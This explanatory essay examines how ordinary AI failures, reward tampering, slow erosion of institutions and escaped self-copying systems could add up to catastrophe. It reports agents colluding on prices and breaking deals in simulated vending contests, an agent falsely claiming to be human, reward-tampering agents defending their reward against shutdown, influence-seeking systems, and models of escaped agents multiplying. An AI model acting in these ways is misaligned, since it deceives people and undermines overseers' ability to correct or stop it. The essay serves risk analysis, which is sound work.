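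Financial limits also offer no protection against a failure that makes a profit. Futurism reports that in a simulated competition between vending agents, Claude Opus 4.6 organised a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a later contest in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 began coordinating prices by email. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. An objective that rewards only profit will produce such behaviour without any bug in the code.

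Limits on computing and access work the same way. A spending cap stops a runaway program, and a temporary password expires. Both work only if someone set them beforehand and the system cannot get more computing or access. Whether present systems can obtain their own computing is a separate question that depends on evidence about copying and theft.

### People noticing and switching it off

The delay before people stop a failing system is the time they take to notice the fault, agree to stop the system, and then stop it. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 hospital appointments a day and wrongly cancels 1 per cent of them. If patients complain and staff work out the cause in three days, and the hospital takes two more to agree to switch the agent off, the agent will have wrongly cancelled 100 appointments. If the agent does not notify patients and staff find the error only in a monthly audit, it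 will have wrongly cancelled 600 before anyone starts to discuss switching it off.

People notice a failure sooner when the AI behaves strangely. The first vending agent at Anthropic's offices lost money, offered steep discounts and claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, according to Observer. The office was full of AI researchers, who were bound to notice. A cartel is harder to spot because it looks like good management in the monthly accounts.

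People have another chance to notice an AI's mistake when they have to do the physical work it orders. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose agents made every business decision but could pay the company's staff to restock the machines. Someone who has to carry forty boxes of the wrong product is likely to ask about it, while the same order in an automated warehouse might go through unnoticed.

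Once people notice a failure, they still need the authority to stop the system, a switch that works, and a way to manage without it. A vending machine can stand idle for a week, but a hospital that relies on one agent for all its appointments may prefer an agent that gets 1 per cent of them wrong to having no appointments at all, in which case the failure continues even though everyone knows about it.

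Intermittent faults are the hardest to catch in advance. A mistake that a model makes every time shows up on the first test of that task, but if a fault appears in one attempt out of 200, there is a 61 per cent chance that 100 tests will miss it.

### Tampering with its own reward

If a system trained by reinforcement learning could set its own reward, it could skip its job. OpenAI's game-playing agent earned its high score within the rules of the game, but reward tampering interferes with the measurement itself, for example by holding one parcel in front of a scanner all day or writing the maximum score into the computer's memory.

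One view is that such a system sits passively until someone turns it off, because it already has the highest possible score. Bostrom rejects this view in *Superintelligence*. He argues that a machine that cares about future reward would have a use for resources and for protection against interruption, much as a drug addict still has to secure the next dose.

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne worked this out in more detail in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022). They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 according to how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen so far fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. A capable agent unsure which is right has a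 reason to run an easy experiment, such as putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If reward follows the paper, the agent has learned that it can get the maximum reward without improving the world.

The agent then has to keep the paper in place. People or an accident might remove it, and the agent could always make the arrangement a little safer by using more energy or materials. People need these resources too, and Cohen and his colleagues conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably come into conflict with people over them and win, with catastrophic results.

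This argument depends heavily on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose it collects a reward of 1 each day, and people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down each day. If it values all future days equally, its expected total is 100. Cutting the daily risk to 0.1 per cent raises the total to 1,000, so almost any effort at self-defence is worthwhile. If it instead values each day half as much as the one before, the same reduction in risk raises its expected total from 1.980 to 1.998. That is a gain of less than 1 per cent, which a small effort would cancel out.

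A system might therefore plausibly stay passive if it looks only a short way ahead, doesn't understand that people can end its reward, or can't stop them from doing so. Cohen and his colleagues list short-sighted agents and agents that imitate people among the ways to avoid their conclusion. Their argument also assumes that training by reward produces a system that seeks reward. Many researchers dispute this, because training could instead leave a system with habits or aims that earned reward in the past, and such a system might have no interest in the camera.

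Nobody has tested the argument on an agent of the kind it describes, but it does show that reward tampering less reliably brings a failure to an end as systems get better at planning. An agent that tampers with its reward and then becomes passive also stops doing its job, which gives people a reason to switch it off. An agent that understood this would have an incentive to keep doing some work.

### The "hot mess" measurements

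An agent that defends its reward for years needs to keep pursuing the same goal. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing a goal nobody intended, or will be a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and used Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters to study the effect of size. All of these models were current when they did the work in summer 2025.

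The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), and software repairs from SWE-bench, where an agent edits real code and automatic tests check the result. Other questions dealt with AI safety, such as how a model responds to the prospect of being disconnected. The models generally tried each question at least 30 times so that the researchers could see whether they kept going wrong in the same way.

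They split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance measures how far single attempts scatter around that average. A model that picks B every time when the answer is C has only bias. For multiple-choice questions the paper uses a version based on probabilities:

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f)

y is the correct answer, f is the set of probabilities the model gives the options on one attempt, and f̄ is a kind of average of f over attempts. D is the KL divergence, the same measure of difference that kept GPT-2's text fluent after the sign error. The first term corresponds to bias² and the second is the variance. For the software repairs, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured the squared distance from a perfect record.

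Error incoherence is the total variance divided by the total error. It runs from 0, when a model always makes the same error, to 1, when its errors are purely random. Two invented systems show how it behaves:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Bias² | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Error | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Error incoherence | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Error after averaging four attempts | 0.325 | 0.02 |

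The clearest finding from Hägele and colleagues is that models' errors were more incoherent on questions where they reasoned longer. Coding agents' errors were also more incoherent when they took more actions. Hard questions take longer, so to control for difficulty they also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half of the attempts was more incoherent than the shorter half, with about the same accuracy.

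That comparison leaves another explanation open. A short chain of reasoning may justify only one or two of the answers to a question, while a long one can justify almost any of them. The scatter would then come from the question, and any model that reasoned about it at length would show the same pattern.

The results on model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models got larger, their errors on easy questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the paper describes this trend as noisy. A separate experiment trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger models lost bias much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for before they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also reports a survey in which one group ranked various animals, people, organisations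 and AI models by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

Averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers but did not change bias. In the table, averaging four attempts removes more than half of System B's error but hardly reduces System A's. Averaging is useful for exam questions but less useful for agents, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

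Hägele and colleagues infer from this that future AI systems will sometimes cause industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In a blog post about the work, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down.

The paper makes an exception for badly chosen objectives. If developers train a system on the wrong objective, greater capability makes it pursue that objective more exactly, so most of its error should eventually be consistent rather than random. Mundane failures include both this kind, such as a profit-seeking cartel, and hot messes, such as a distracted plant operator.

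### What the critics say

RobertM's complaint in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* is mainly about the word "incoherence". System B has less bias and less variance than System A, and one-eighth of the error, yet its score of 0.80 makes it sound badly confused. The score is high only because so little of System B's small error is bias. By the same measure, a rock is perfectly coherent. RobertM also gives a more extreme case, with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which puts the score very close to 1, and asks why that should reassure anyone.

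The objection is sound. A superintelligent system that almost always achieved its aims could have a high score because its few errors were scattered. The score describes the make-up of a system's errors, but not how often it errs or how much harm it can do.

RobertM also thinks the paper emphasises the wrong results on model size. Incoherence in the Gemma3 models fell as size increased on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest group. The small models in the surface experiment had a lot of bias because they lacked ability, which is different from having the wrong goal. A system that hid its aims would look friendly, though perhaps slightly erratic, as long as anyone was measuring it. RobertM accepts that the paper could honestly have reported the result on length.

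The paper also argues that systems which steadily optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems of this kind, so nobody should expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM replies that the same is true of systems that write grammatical English, and that companies are making that effort. This seems right, since AI companies sell agents that can stick to a long task, and the vending results suggest they are getting better at making them.

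One commenter under the post finds the result on length trivial, since harder tasks cause more mistakes of every kind and there is no reason for a hidden wrong goal to grow along with them. Another points out that good play sometimes requires randomness, as in poker, so the best player would play differently from game to game and might count as incoherent.

One commenter defends the paper by arguing that a powerful system with the wrong objective should know the best way to pursue it, and should therefore fail the same way each time. Scattered errors would then be some evidence that a system isn't of that kind. But the commenter calls this evidence extremely weak, and RobertM replies that a scheming system could produce either pattern of errors. The commenter's argument is somewhat persuasive for systems that aren't hiding anything, which probably includes most of those in the experiments.

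One of the paper's authors replied that the term "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name and promised a revision. By April 2026 the paper used the term "error-incoherence". The blog post now describes the results as "a piece of evidence" instead of "evidence", and has a new paragraph on the method's limits. These changes are smaller than the criticism called for. The abstract still extrapolates from the measurements to a future of industrial accidents, and the paper still includes the argument about vanishingly rare optimisers.

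### Whether incoherent failures end by themselves

Error incoherence compares separate attempts at a task, so we can't use it to tell whether a hot mess's failure will soon end, which depends on what happens within a single attempt. The author who replied to RobertM draws the same distinction and lists the consistency of errors within one attempt among the things the paper did not study.

Suppose an agent does its job correctly in 95 per cent of runs, but in the other 5 per cent it misreads its instructions at the start and deletes records until someone stops it. If a good run scores 0 and a bad run scores 1, the average is 0.05, bias² is 0.0025 and the variance is 0.0475. Error incoherence is therefore 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, even though the agent does the same harmful thing throughout every bad run. With this scoring, incoherence equals 1 minus the failure rate, so rarer failures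 look more incoherent.

In the original Vending-Bench, agents' errors varied widely between runs, and the same model could do well in one run and collapse in the next. Within a run, though, an agent that went wrong usually did not recover. The Haiku agent, for example, kept threatening its supplier over the same imaginary debt for weeks.

Incoherent failures are therefore not always self-limiting. Some are, because an agent that changes course every hour is unlikely to finish anything that takes a month, including the long, patient plans that worry people most. Others persist because the agent keeps making the same mistake. A few end within a second but leave permanent damage. A company that runs 10,000 copies of the record-keeping agent should expect about 500 of them to be deleting records, even though any one copy would probably have passed its test.

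## How ordinary failures can add up to a catastrophe

Different faults can add up, just as copies of one faulty agent can. This is the main difficulty for the first claim, which compares a takeoff with a limited failure, because many limited failures may have no limit when taken together.

Failures add up in two ways. In a system whose parts depend closely on each other, one small fault can set off others within seconds. Over years, many unrelated harms can weaken the institutions that would otherwise repair the damage.

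### Complex systems with little slack

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems have complex interactions, in which parts affect each other in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with no spare time or materials to absorb a mistake.

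At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open. A control panel light suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators concluded that the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. Either of these minor faults would have been easy to deal with alone.

People can usually manage a system that has only one of Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling. A university is complex, but if two lecturers turn up at the same room, one of them can find another room. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers understand how it fails. Perrow worried about systems that have both properties, and he warned that extra safety equipment can make them worse by adding more parts that interact.

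Perrow's theory is hard to refute, since a supporter can say that any plant with a clean record just hasn't had its accident yet. Critics point to air traffic control and aircraft carriers, which are complex and tightly coupled but have had few disasters over decades. The theory works better as a guide to where small faults are likely to spread than as a forecast. Connecting AI agents to one another adds to a business the kind of complexity and tight coupling Perrow warned about, because one agent's output becomes another's input within seconds and nobody can list in advance what an agent might write.

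Perrow wanted society to redesign or abandon the worst of these systems. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies his idea to AI but disagrees with his remedy. It argues that society can decide that having accidents is better than rebuilding a technology, and can learn from each accident. That is reasonable as long as people are still able to learn after each one.

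### Two trading failures

On 6 May 2010 a mutual fund company set an ordinary trading program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by the American market regulators CFTC and SEC, the program set its selling speed by the volume of trading and ignored the price. High-speed traders were passing contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a falling market.

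By 2:45 p.m. it had sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion. According to the regulators' report, as quoted in Mother Jones (2010), investors who wanted to get out had by then sold a net 80,000 contracts, while those who wanted to hold them had bought only 50,000.

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program continued until 2:51, so it sold the other 40,000 or so contracts into a rising market. The pause gave buyers time to look at the price, which ended the crash in the E-Mini without anyone first having to find out what had caused it.

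The stock market had no such pause and kept falling, as CME Group, the exchange's owner, pointed out in its testimony. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices more than 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments earlier. CME had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but slides by the SEC and CFTC (2010) also date the rebound from the halt. CME also disputed that the fund's order had started the crash, but that is a separate question from what stopped it.

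Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, had a worse failure on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces it to code called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had filled the whole order. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the filled shares and did not test whether Power Peg would still stop. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, but a technician missed one of the eight servers.

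When the market opened, the setting activated Power Peg on that server, and the software kept placing trades for customer orders that Knight had already filled. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Knight had several chances to prevent this or stop it sooner. From 8:01 that morning an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alarms and nobody acted on them. The account where the unwanted trades piled up had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block an order. At a steady rate, the position would have passed that limit in under a second. Senior staff watched the position grow on a screen that gave no alerts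 and did not display the limits. Then, with the system still connected to the market, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

Every E-Mini trade had to pass through the exchange, where a price movement alone triggered the halt. At Knight, trading continued until someone understood the fault. Outsiders' incentives also differed. Cheap futures attracted buyers, who pushed the price back up, but traders profiting from Knight's mistake had no reason to tell the firm.

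A five-second pause would not have saved Knight, because Power Peg would have resumed sending orders as soon as it ended. Somebody had to disconnect it, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to. An automatic stop therefore has to suit the failure. A short break can be enough for a panic among many traders, but a faulty program has to stay off until someone repairs it.

Neither accident was close to a catastrophe. The main share indices closed about 3 per cent down on the day of the flash crash, and Knight itself bore most of the loss from its accident. Exchanges also reversed part of the damage by cancelling nearly 21,000 of the flash crash trades, according to the Lincoln Daily News. The effects of a blackout can't be undone in this way, so a fault that spread as fast through hospitals or power stations would do far more lasting harm.

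### Damage that builds up over years

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a much slower process. She contrasts it with decisive risk, the usual story in which very powerful AI ends or cripples humanity in one sudden event. Under accumulative risk, many smaller AI-driven harms weaken society until a modest shock brings it down for good. Her argument has five steps:

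1. Many AI systems cause local harms, none of them existential.
2. The harms spread between the economy, politics and the military, and make each other worse.
3. Society loses its ability to correct itself, so each new harm is harder to repair.
4. Past some threshold, a modest shock sets off a cascade of failures.
5. Society never recovers.

The harms can come from criminals, governments or careless companies, and from systems that work as their owners intended, so none of this requires an AI system with misaligned goals.

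Kasirzadeh illustrates the argument with an imagined scenario set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Forged video and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens constantly, and the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

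Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that were already unstable, and the losses lead to riots. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. Once-minor errors in AI systems get worse in the turmoil and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

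The first two steps are easy to accept. The shock is harder to accept, because an attack that blacks out three continents isn't modest and would be a disaster for a healthy society too. The years of accumulated damage matter only if society could have survived the same attack in 2025 but not in 2040, and the scenario doesn't establish that. The scenario also relies on an attacker, but a mundane cause, such as a faulty update to software that most grid operators use, could replace the attack without changing what follows.

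The final step has the least support. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing COVID-19. The pandemic is good evidence of how fast trouble spreads, but world output was back above its pre-pandemic level by the end of 2021. A better reply might be that earlier collapses were local, so neighbours could help or move in, whereas a worldwide collapse would leave no neighbours able to do either. Kasirzadeh lists modelling these feedbacks and finding ways to detect an approaching threshold as work still to do.

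### Losing control while the systems work

The first part of *What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes people losing control without any blackout. Training works best on goals people can measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make people safe, or to raise reported profits than to make a company useful. In this scenario, as such systems run more of society, the figures keep improving while the things they were supposed to measure get worse, and people find it increasingly hard to change course. The cause is a badly chosen objective, so this is a mundane failure repeated across a whole economy.

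The second part does need misaligned goals. Some systems come to seek influence, because a system that wants influence has a reason to do well in training. They behave well until a war or disaster strains society, and then many fail at once. Christiano makes clear in comments under the essay that this scenario includes control of the military.

He also says there that the slow first part could look brief to an outsider, perhaps around a year, because he expects dangerous AI to arrive only shortly before extremely rapid progress. So even in this slow story, a rapid takeoff soon follows. Carl Shulman, another researcher, doubts in the same discussion that the slow part would last. He thinks that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will use it to build better AI and undo most of the damage. If they have already lost the power to undo it, he expects the loss to soon become almost total.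 His view that AI could undo the damage is plausible for technical faults, but good AI may not be enough to undo a social harm if the people who profit from the harm also control the AI.

Andrew Critch argued in a 2021 essay that many AI systems can together cause a catastrophe even if none of them is faulty. In his example, companies replace managers with software because those that keep human managers lose business. The automated firms trade mostly with each other, too fast for boards or regulators to follow. Their output grows until they use up things people need, such as farmland and drinking water. Shutting down one firm hardly helps, because another takes its customers.

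Each system in this story can do what its company wants, and the conflict is between the competing firms and everyone else. Critch adds a reason why switching off a faulty system might not end the harm. But the owners need water too, and they could tell their systems to negotiate a limit. The story works only if the owners fail to agree or notice the danger too late.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains why people might be unable to reverse such a process. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does the work and its owners pay the taxes, a government loses very little by neglecting its citizens, and strikes have no effect. Votes still count, but companies that no longer depend on people can spend heavily to influence how people vote.

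This argument also doesn't require any individual AI system to have misaligned goals, and it explains why the catastrophe would be permanent, which Kasirzadeh's scenario does not. But it gives less support to the claim that mundane failures are dangerous, because AI that does everybody's job well has not malfunctioned. The outcome it predicts also isn't certain. Some governments that live on oil revenue neglect their citizens, but Norway's does not.

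### The case for repair

"AI as Normal Technology," an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that societies will adapt. People test a system on minor jobs before giving it major ones, so they would never let a robot run a factory if it stole paperclips because someone told it to hurry. Companies that cause accidents usually lose money. Engineers already have fail-safes, circuit breakers and ways to limit what each program can access.

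Narayanan and Kapoor say that when competition leads companies to neglect safety, regulation has a good record of fixing the problem, as it did with steamboats, meatpacking and aviation. Safety can also be good for business. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo has been cautious and is ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

They agree with Kasirzadeh that gradual, systemic harms deserve more attention than a sudden takeover, but they expect these harms to be "extremely serious" but "unlikely to be existential". They also object that her account relies heavily on attackers, whereas they worry about people and companies using AI to pursue their own interests.

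But their exceptions cover much of the accumulative argument. They admit that regulators have been slow to deal with social media, because it is hard to prove which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Unlike most car crashes, a decline in public trust can't be traced to a cause. A very large company might also do enormous damage before its bad safety record put it out of business. Their example is an agent that controls almost every consumer device and wipes out data on a vast scale. They leave out military AI, although Kasirzadeh's scenario ends in war.

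Knight Capital's failure casts some doubt on the idea that accidents lead to fixes. After the flash crash, the SEC approved rules that stop trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports. In November 2010 the SEC also adopted a rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. That rule was in force when Knight failed, and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied.

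Knight had also had its own warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem, but the SEC found that the firm did not ask more broadly whether it could stop other systems from sending bad orders.

Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about the pace of repair in their later writing. In 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argued for resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, over trying to restrict who can have powerful AI. Its main precedent is the computer worm, which did billions of dollars of damage. People responded with better operating systems, faster repairs and rewards for finding security holes, without restricting access to computers.

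The same essay concedes that this transition was painful and the AI transition won't be smooth by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended, and the essay calls the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. Narayanan's slides are more optimistic about preparations for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." The essay makes that hard to believe, because resilience protects people only once someone has funded it. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that resilience matters for diffuse harms as well as catastrophic ones, so the shortfall affects both.

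Some of the optimism also rests on uncertain forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting world events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong about persuasion, the manipulation in Kasirzadeh's scenario becomes more plausible, though society might still be able to recover.

### Whether damage can outrun repair

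The accumulative argument holds only if damage outpaces repair. Suppose we score the damage to a society's institutions from 0 to 100, where 100 is collapse, and AI causes h points of new damage a year. If people repair a fifth of the existing damage each year, the total settles at 5h, which is 10 points when h is 2 and 20 when h is 4. The damage therefore levels off unless h keeps growing.

Now suppose that damage also weakens repair, because it affects the people and institutions that do the repairing. If D is the total damage, a simple version is

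dD/dt = h − 0.2 · D · (1 − D/100)

Repair now reaches a maximum of 5 points a year when damage stands at 50. Beyond that, more damage means less repair.

| New damage per year | Total settles at | Sudden extra damage that leads to collapse | Time for a small shock to fade by about two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 77 | 6.5 years |
| 4 | 28 | 45 | 11 years |
| 4.9 | 43 | 14 | 35 years |
| 5.1 | Never settles | None needed | Does not fade |

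The numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern Kasirzadeh describes. A society with 4.9 points of new damage a year looks battered but stable, yet a shock less than a fifth as large as the one needed in the top row will make it collapse. This threshold exists only because damage is assumed to weaken repair. With a constant repair rate, the society would recover from any shock short of total collapse.

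The last column suggests measuring how quickly societies recover from ordinary shocks. If the argument is right, recovery should slow as they approach the threshold. Hospitals and power companies record their outages, so researchers could check whether restoring service takes longer as these organisations rely more on AI. They would have to allow for other causes, such as old equipment. Drills in which a hospital works for a week without its software would show whether staff can still do the job. Researchers could also count how many essential services use the same AI model, since a shared fault could stop the services and the people repairing them from working at the same time.

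History suggests that slow repair is sometimes good enough. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's buggy experiment, disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the internet. An emergency response team with four part-time workers was announced five weeks later, and an international network of such teams took until about 2005 to assemble, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The internet grew enormously in those 17 years and did not collapse. But the foundation warns that AI may not allow that much time.

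Even if damage happened faster than people could repair it, it might not be permanent. Germany and Japan rebuilt within a couple of decades of 1945, with substantial outside help. After a worldwide collapse there would be no outside help, but survivors, books and working tools would probably remain in many places. Mundane failures could plausibly cause a catastrophe by outpacing repair, but it would be existential only if something also permanently prevented the survivors from rebuilding, which neither a blackout nor a market crash does.

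The disempowerment that Kulveit and his colleagues describe could last longer, because the people who wanted to reverse it would have nothing to bargain with. Researchers could gather evidence on this by tracking whether organisations take work back from AI after it fails, and where governments get their money. Income tax and social contributions still provide about half of tax revenue in rich countries. If that share fell steadily while the share paid by AI companies rose, governments would have less reason to care whether their citizens were working or content.

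## The argument that one lasting uncontrolled system is enough

The accumulative argument needs many failures over many years. The second claim needs only one AI system that people fail to stop. It has four premises:

1. So many AI systems run that at least one escapes control.
2. At least one of the systems that escape lasts.
3. A lasting system can do serious harm without becoming more capable.
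4. People remove it too late, or removing it costs too much.

If all four hold, serious harm follows without a takeoff. For that harm to become a catastrophe, the system would have to do far more damage before anyone stopped it. "Escapes control" here covers both a program running on computers its owners can't reach and one running in the owners' own building that they depend on too much to turn off.

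### The chance that at least one escapes

Suppose each of N systems has the same chance p of escaping control in a given year, and that one system's escape makes no difference to the others. The chance that none escapes is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If each of 30,000 systems independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is about 95 per cent, and on average three do.

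But nobody knows p. If it is 1 in a million, the same 30,000 systems give a chance of only 3 per cent a year. That still comes to about 26 per cent over ten years if p stays the same and the number of systems doesn't fall, so a low p mostly delays the problem.

The formula also assumes that escapes are independent, which is unrealistic for AI. Thousands of companies may run the same model behind the same security software, so whatever lets one system escape may let others escape too. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) models unsafe behaviour in groups of large language model (LLM) agents as an epidemic. It treats independence only as a baseline, because shared instructions and common model versions can make failures cluster. The three invented cases below all average three escapes a year.

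| 30,000 systems | Chance of any escape in a year | Average number of escapes in a year that has any |
|---|---|---|
| Every system independent, p = 1 in 10,000 | 95% | About 3 |
| One shared defence with a 1% chance of failing; if it fails, 1 system in 100 escapes | About 1% | About 300 |
| 30 models with 1,000 systems each; a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw that frees all its systems | 0.3% | About 1,000 |

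Clustering therefore makes the first premise less likely to hold in any one year, but makes a bad year much worse. A security team that could handle three escapes might be overwhelmed by 300. The real situation is probably somewhere between the top row and the other two, since systems on the same model still have different owners, tasks and permissions.

The top row gives a 95 per cent chance that at least one system escapes, but an escaped system may not last. If only one in a hundred does, the chance of getting at least one lasting system from 30,000 falls to 3 per cent. It would take about 3 million systems to raise it to 95 per cent.

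### How long it lasts and what it costs

For a system that doesn't copy itself, expected harm has a simple formula:

expected harm = daily harm ÷ daily chance of removal

A system that people have a 10 per cent chance of removing each day lasts ten days on average. If it does $2 million of damage a day, the expected total is $20 million. If the daily chance of removal is 0.1 per cent, it lasts 1,000 days on average and the expected total is $2 billion. The total is 100 times larger only because the system lasts longer, since its capability and daily damage are the same in both cases.

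The formula assumes that the chance of removal stays the same, which is wrong in two ways. One is that the systems that are easiest to remove disappear first. Suppose half of all escaped systems have a 10 per cent daily chance of removal and the other half have a 0.1 per cent chance. After a month, about 96 per cent of the systems still running are from the harder-to-remove half. The average harm per escaped system is about $1 billion, nearly all of it from that half. Averaging the two removal chances first would give an estimate of only $40 million. A security team could therefore clear up most incidents within days and still fail to prevent almost all the harm.

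The other problem, which makes the second claim harder to defend, is that people look more closely for a system that does more damage, so a system that does great harm each day usually doesn't last long. A system that killed 1,000 people a day would have to run for almost three years to kill a million, and it is hard to imagine anyone letting it. A steady harm can continue that long only if people don't trace it to the system or have a strong reason to keep the system running. Software that killed ten patients a day by wrongly refusing them treatment might go unnoticed for years in a country where thousands of people die every day. It would kill about 10,000 people in 1,000 days, which is terrible but far below a catastrophe.

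### When the system makes copies

If a system can copy itself, removing one copy no longer ends the failure. The outcome then depends on the reproduction number R, the average number of new copies that one copy makes before somebody removes it. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last on average, and the line always dies out. The average total number of copies, counting the first, is then 1 + R + R² + ... = 1/(1 − R), which is ten when R = 0.9.

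If R is above 1, the line may survive, but bad luck can still end it early, for example if someone deletes the only copy on the first day. Suppose the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of independent random events. The chance of survival, s, then satisfies

s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

At R = 1.5 this gives about 58 per cent.

| R | Average size of the line | Chance that one line survives | Chance that at least one of three separate lines survives |
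|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 copies | 0% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 10 copies | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% | 44% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% | 93% |
| 2 | No limit | 80% | 99% |

Because the threshold is 1, safeguards that look strict can achieve very little. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) simulates agents that each ask eight times for permission to start a new agent. When an average of 0.9 requests per agent were approved, no population grew to 100,000 agents, but when the average was 1.1, 21 per cent did. At that average, the guard was still refusing about 86 per cent of requests. A fixed limit on the total number of agents contains the population whatever R is, as long as the agents can't run anywhere the limit doesn't apply.

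An R below 1 isn't completely safe either, because new escapes can replace the lines that die out. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026), by an independent researcher, works out what happens when a growing population of authorized agents keeps producing unauthorized ones. Suppose the authorized population grows by 10 per cent a generation, one in a thousand of its members produces an escaped copy each generation, and escaped copies have an R of 0.9. The number of escaped copies settles at about 0.5 per cent of the authorized population and then grows along with it, even though every escaped line is dying out. Cadotte also shows that two kinds of agent, such as one good at earning money and one good at finding computers, can each decline alone but grow together. If each kind has an R of 0.6 alone, and each copy also helps the other kind to make 0.6 more, the combined population grows by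 20 per cent a generation.

Real copying would be less regular than this. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measures how harmful content spreads between AI agents. In its measurements, a few agents do most of the spreading, and R falls below 1 as unaffected agents run out. Uneven spreading helps defenders at the start. If 85 per cent of copies make no new ones and the other 15 per cent make ten each, R is still 1.5, but the chance that a line survives drops from 58 per cent to about 9 per cent. Later, running out of targets stops the growth, but it may not remove existing copies. If people clean a computer without fixing the weakness that let the program in, the program can come back, and the population may settle at a steady size.

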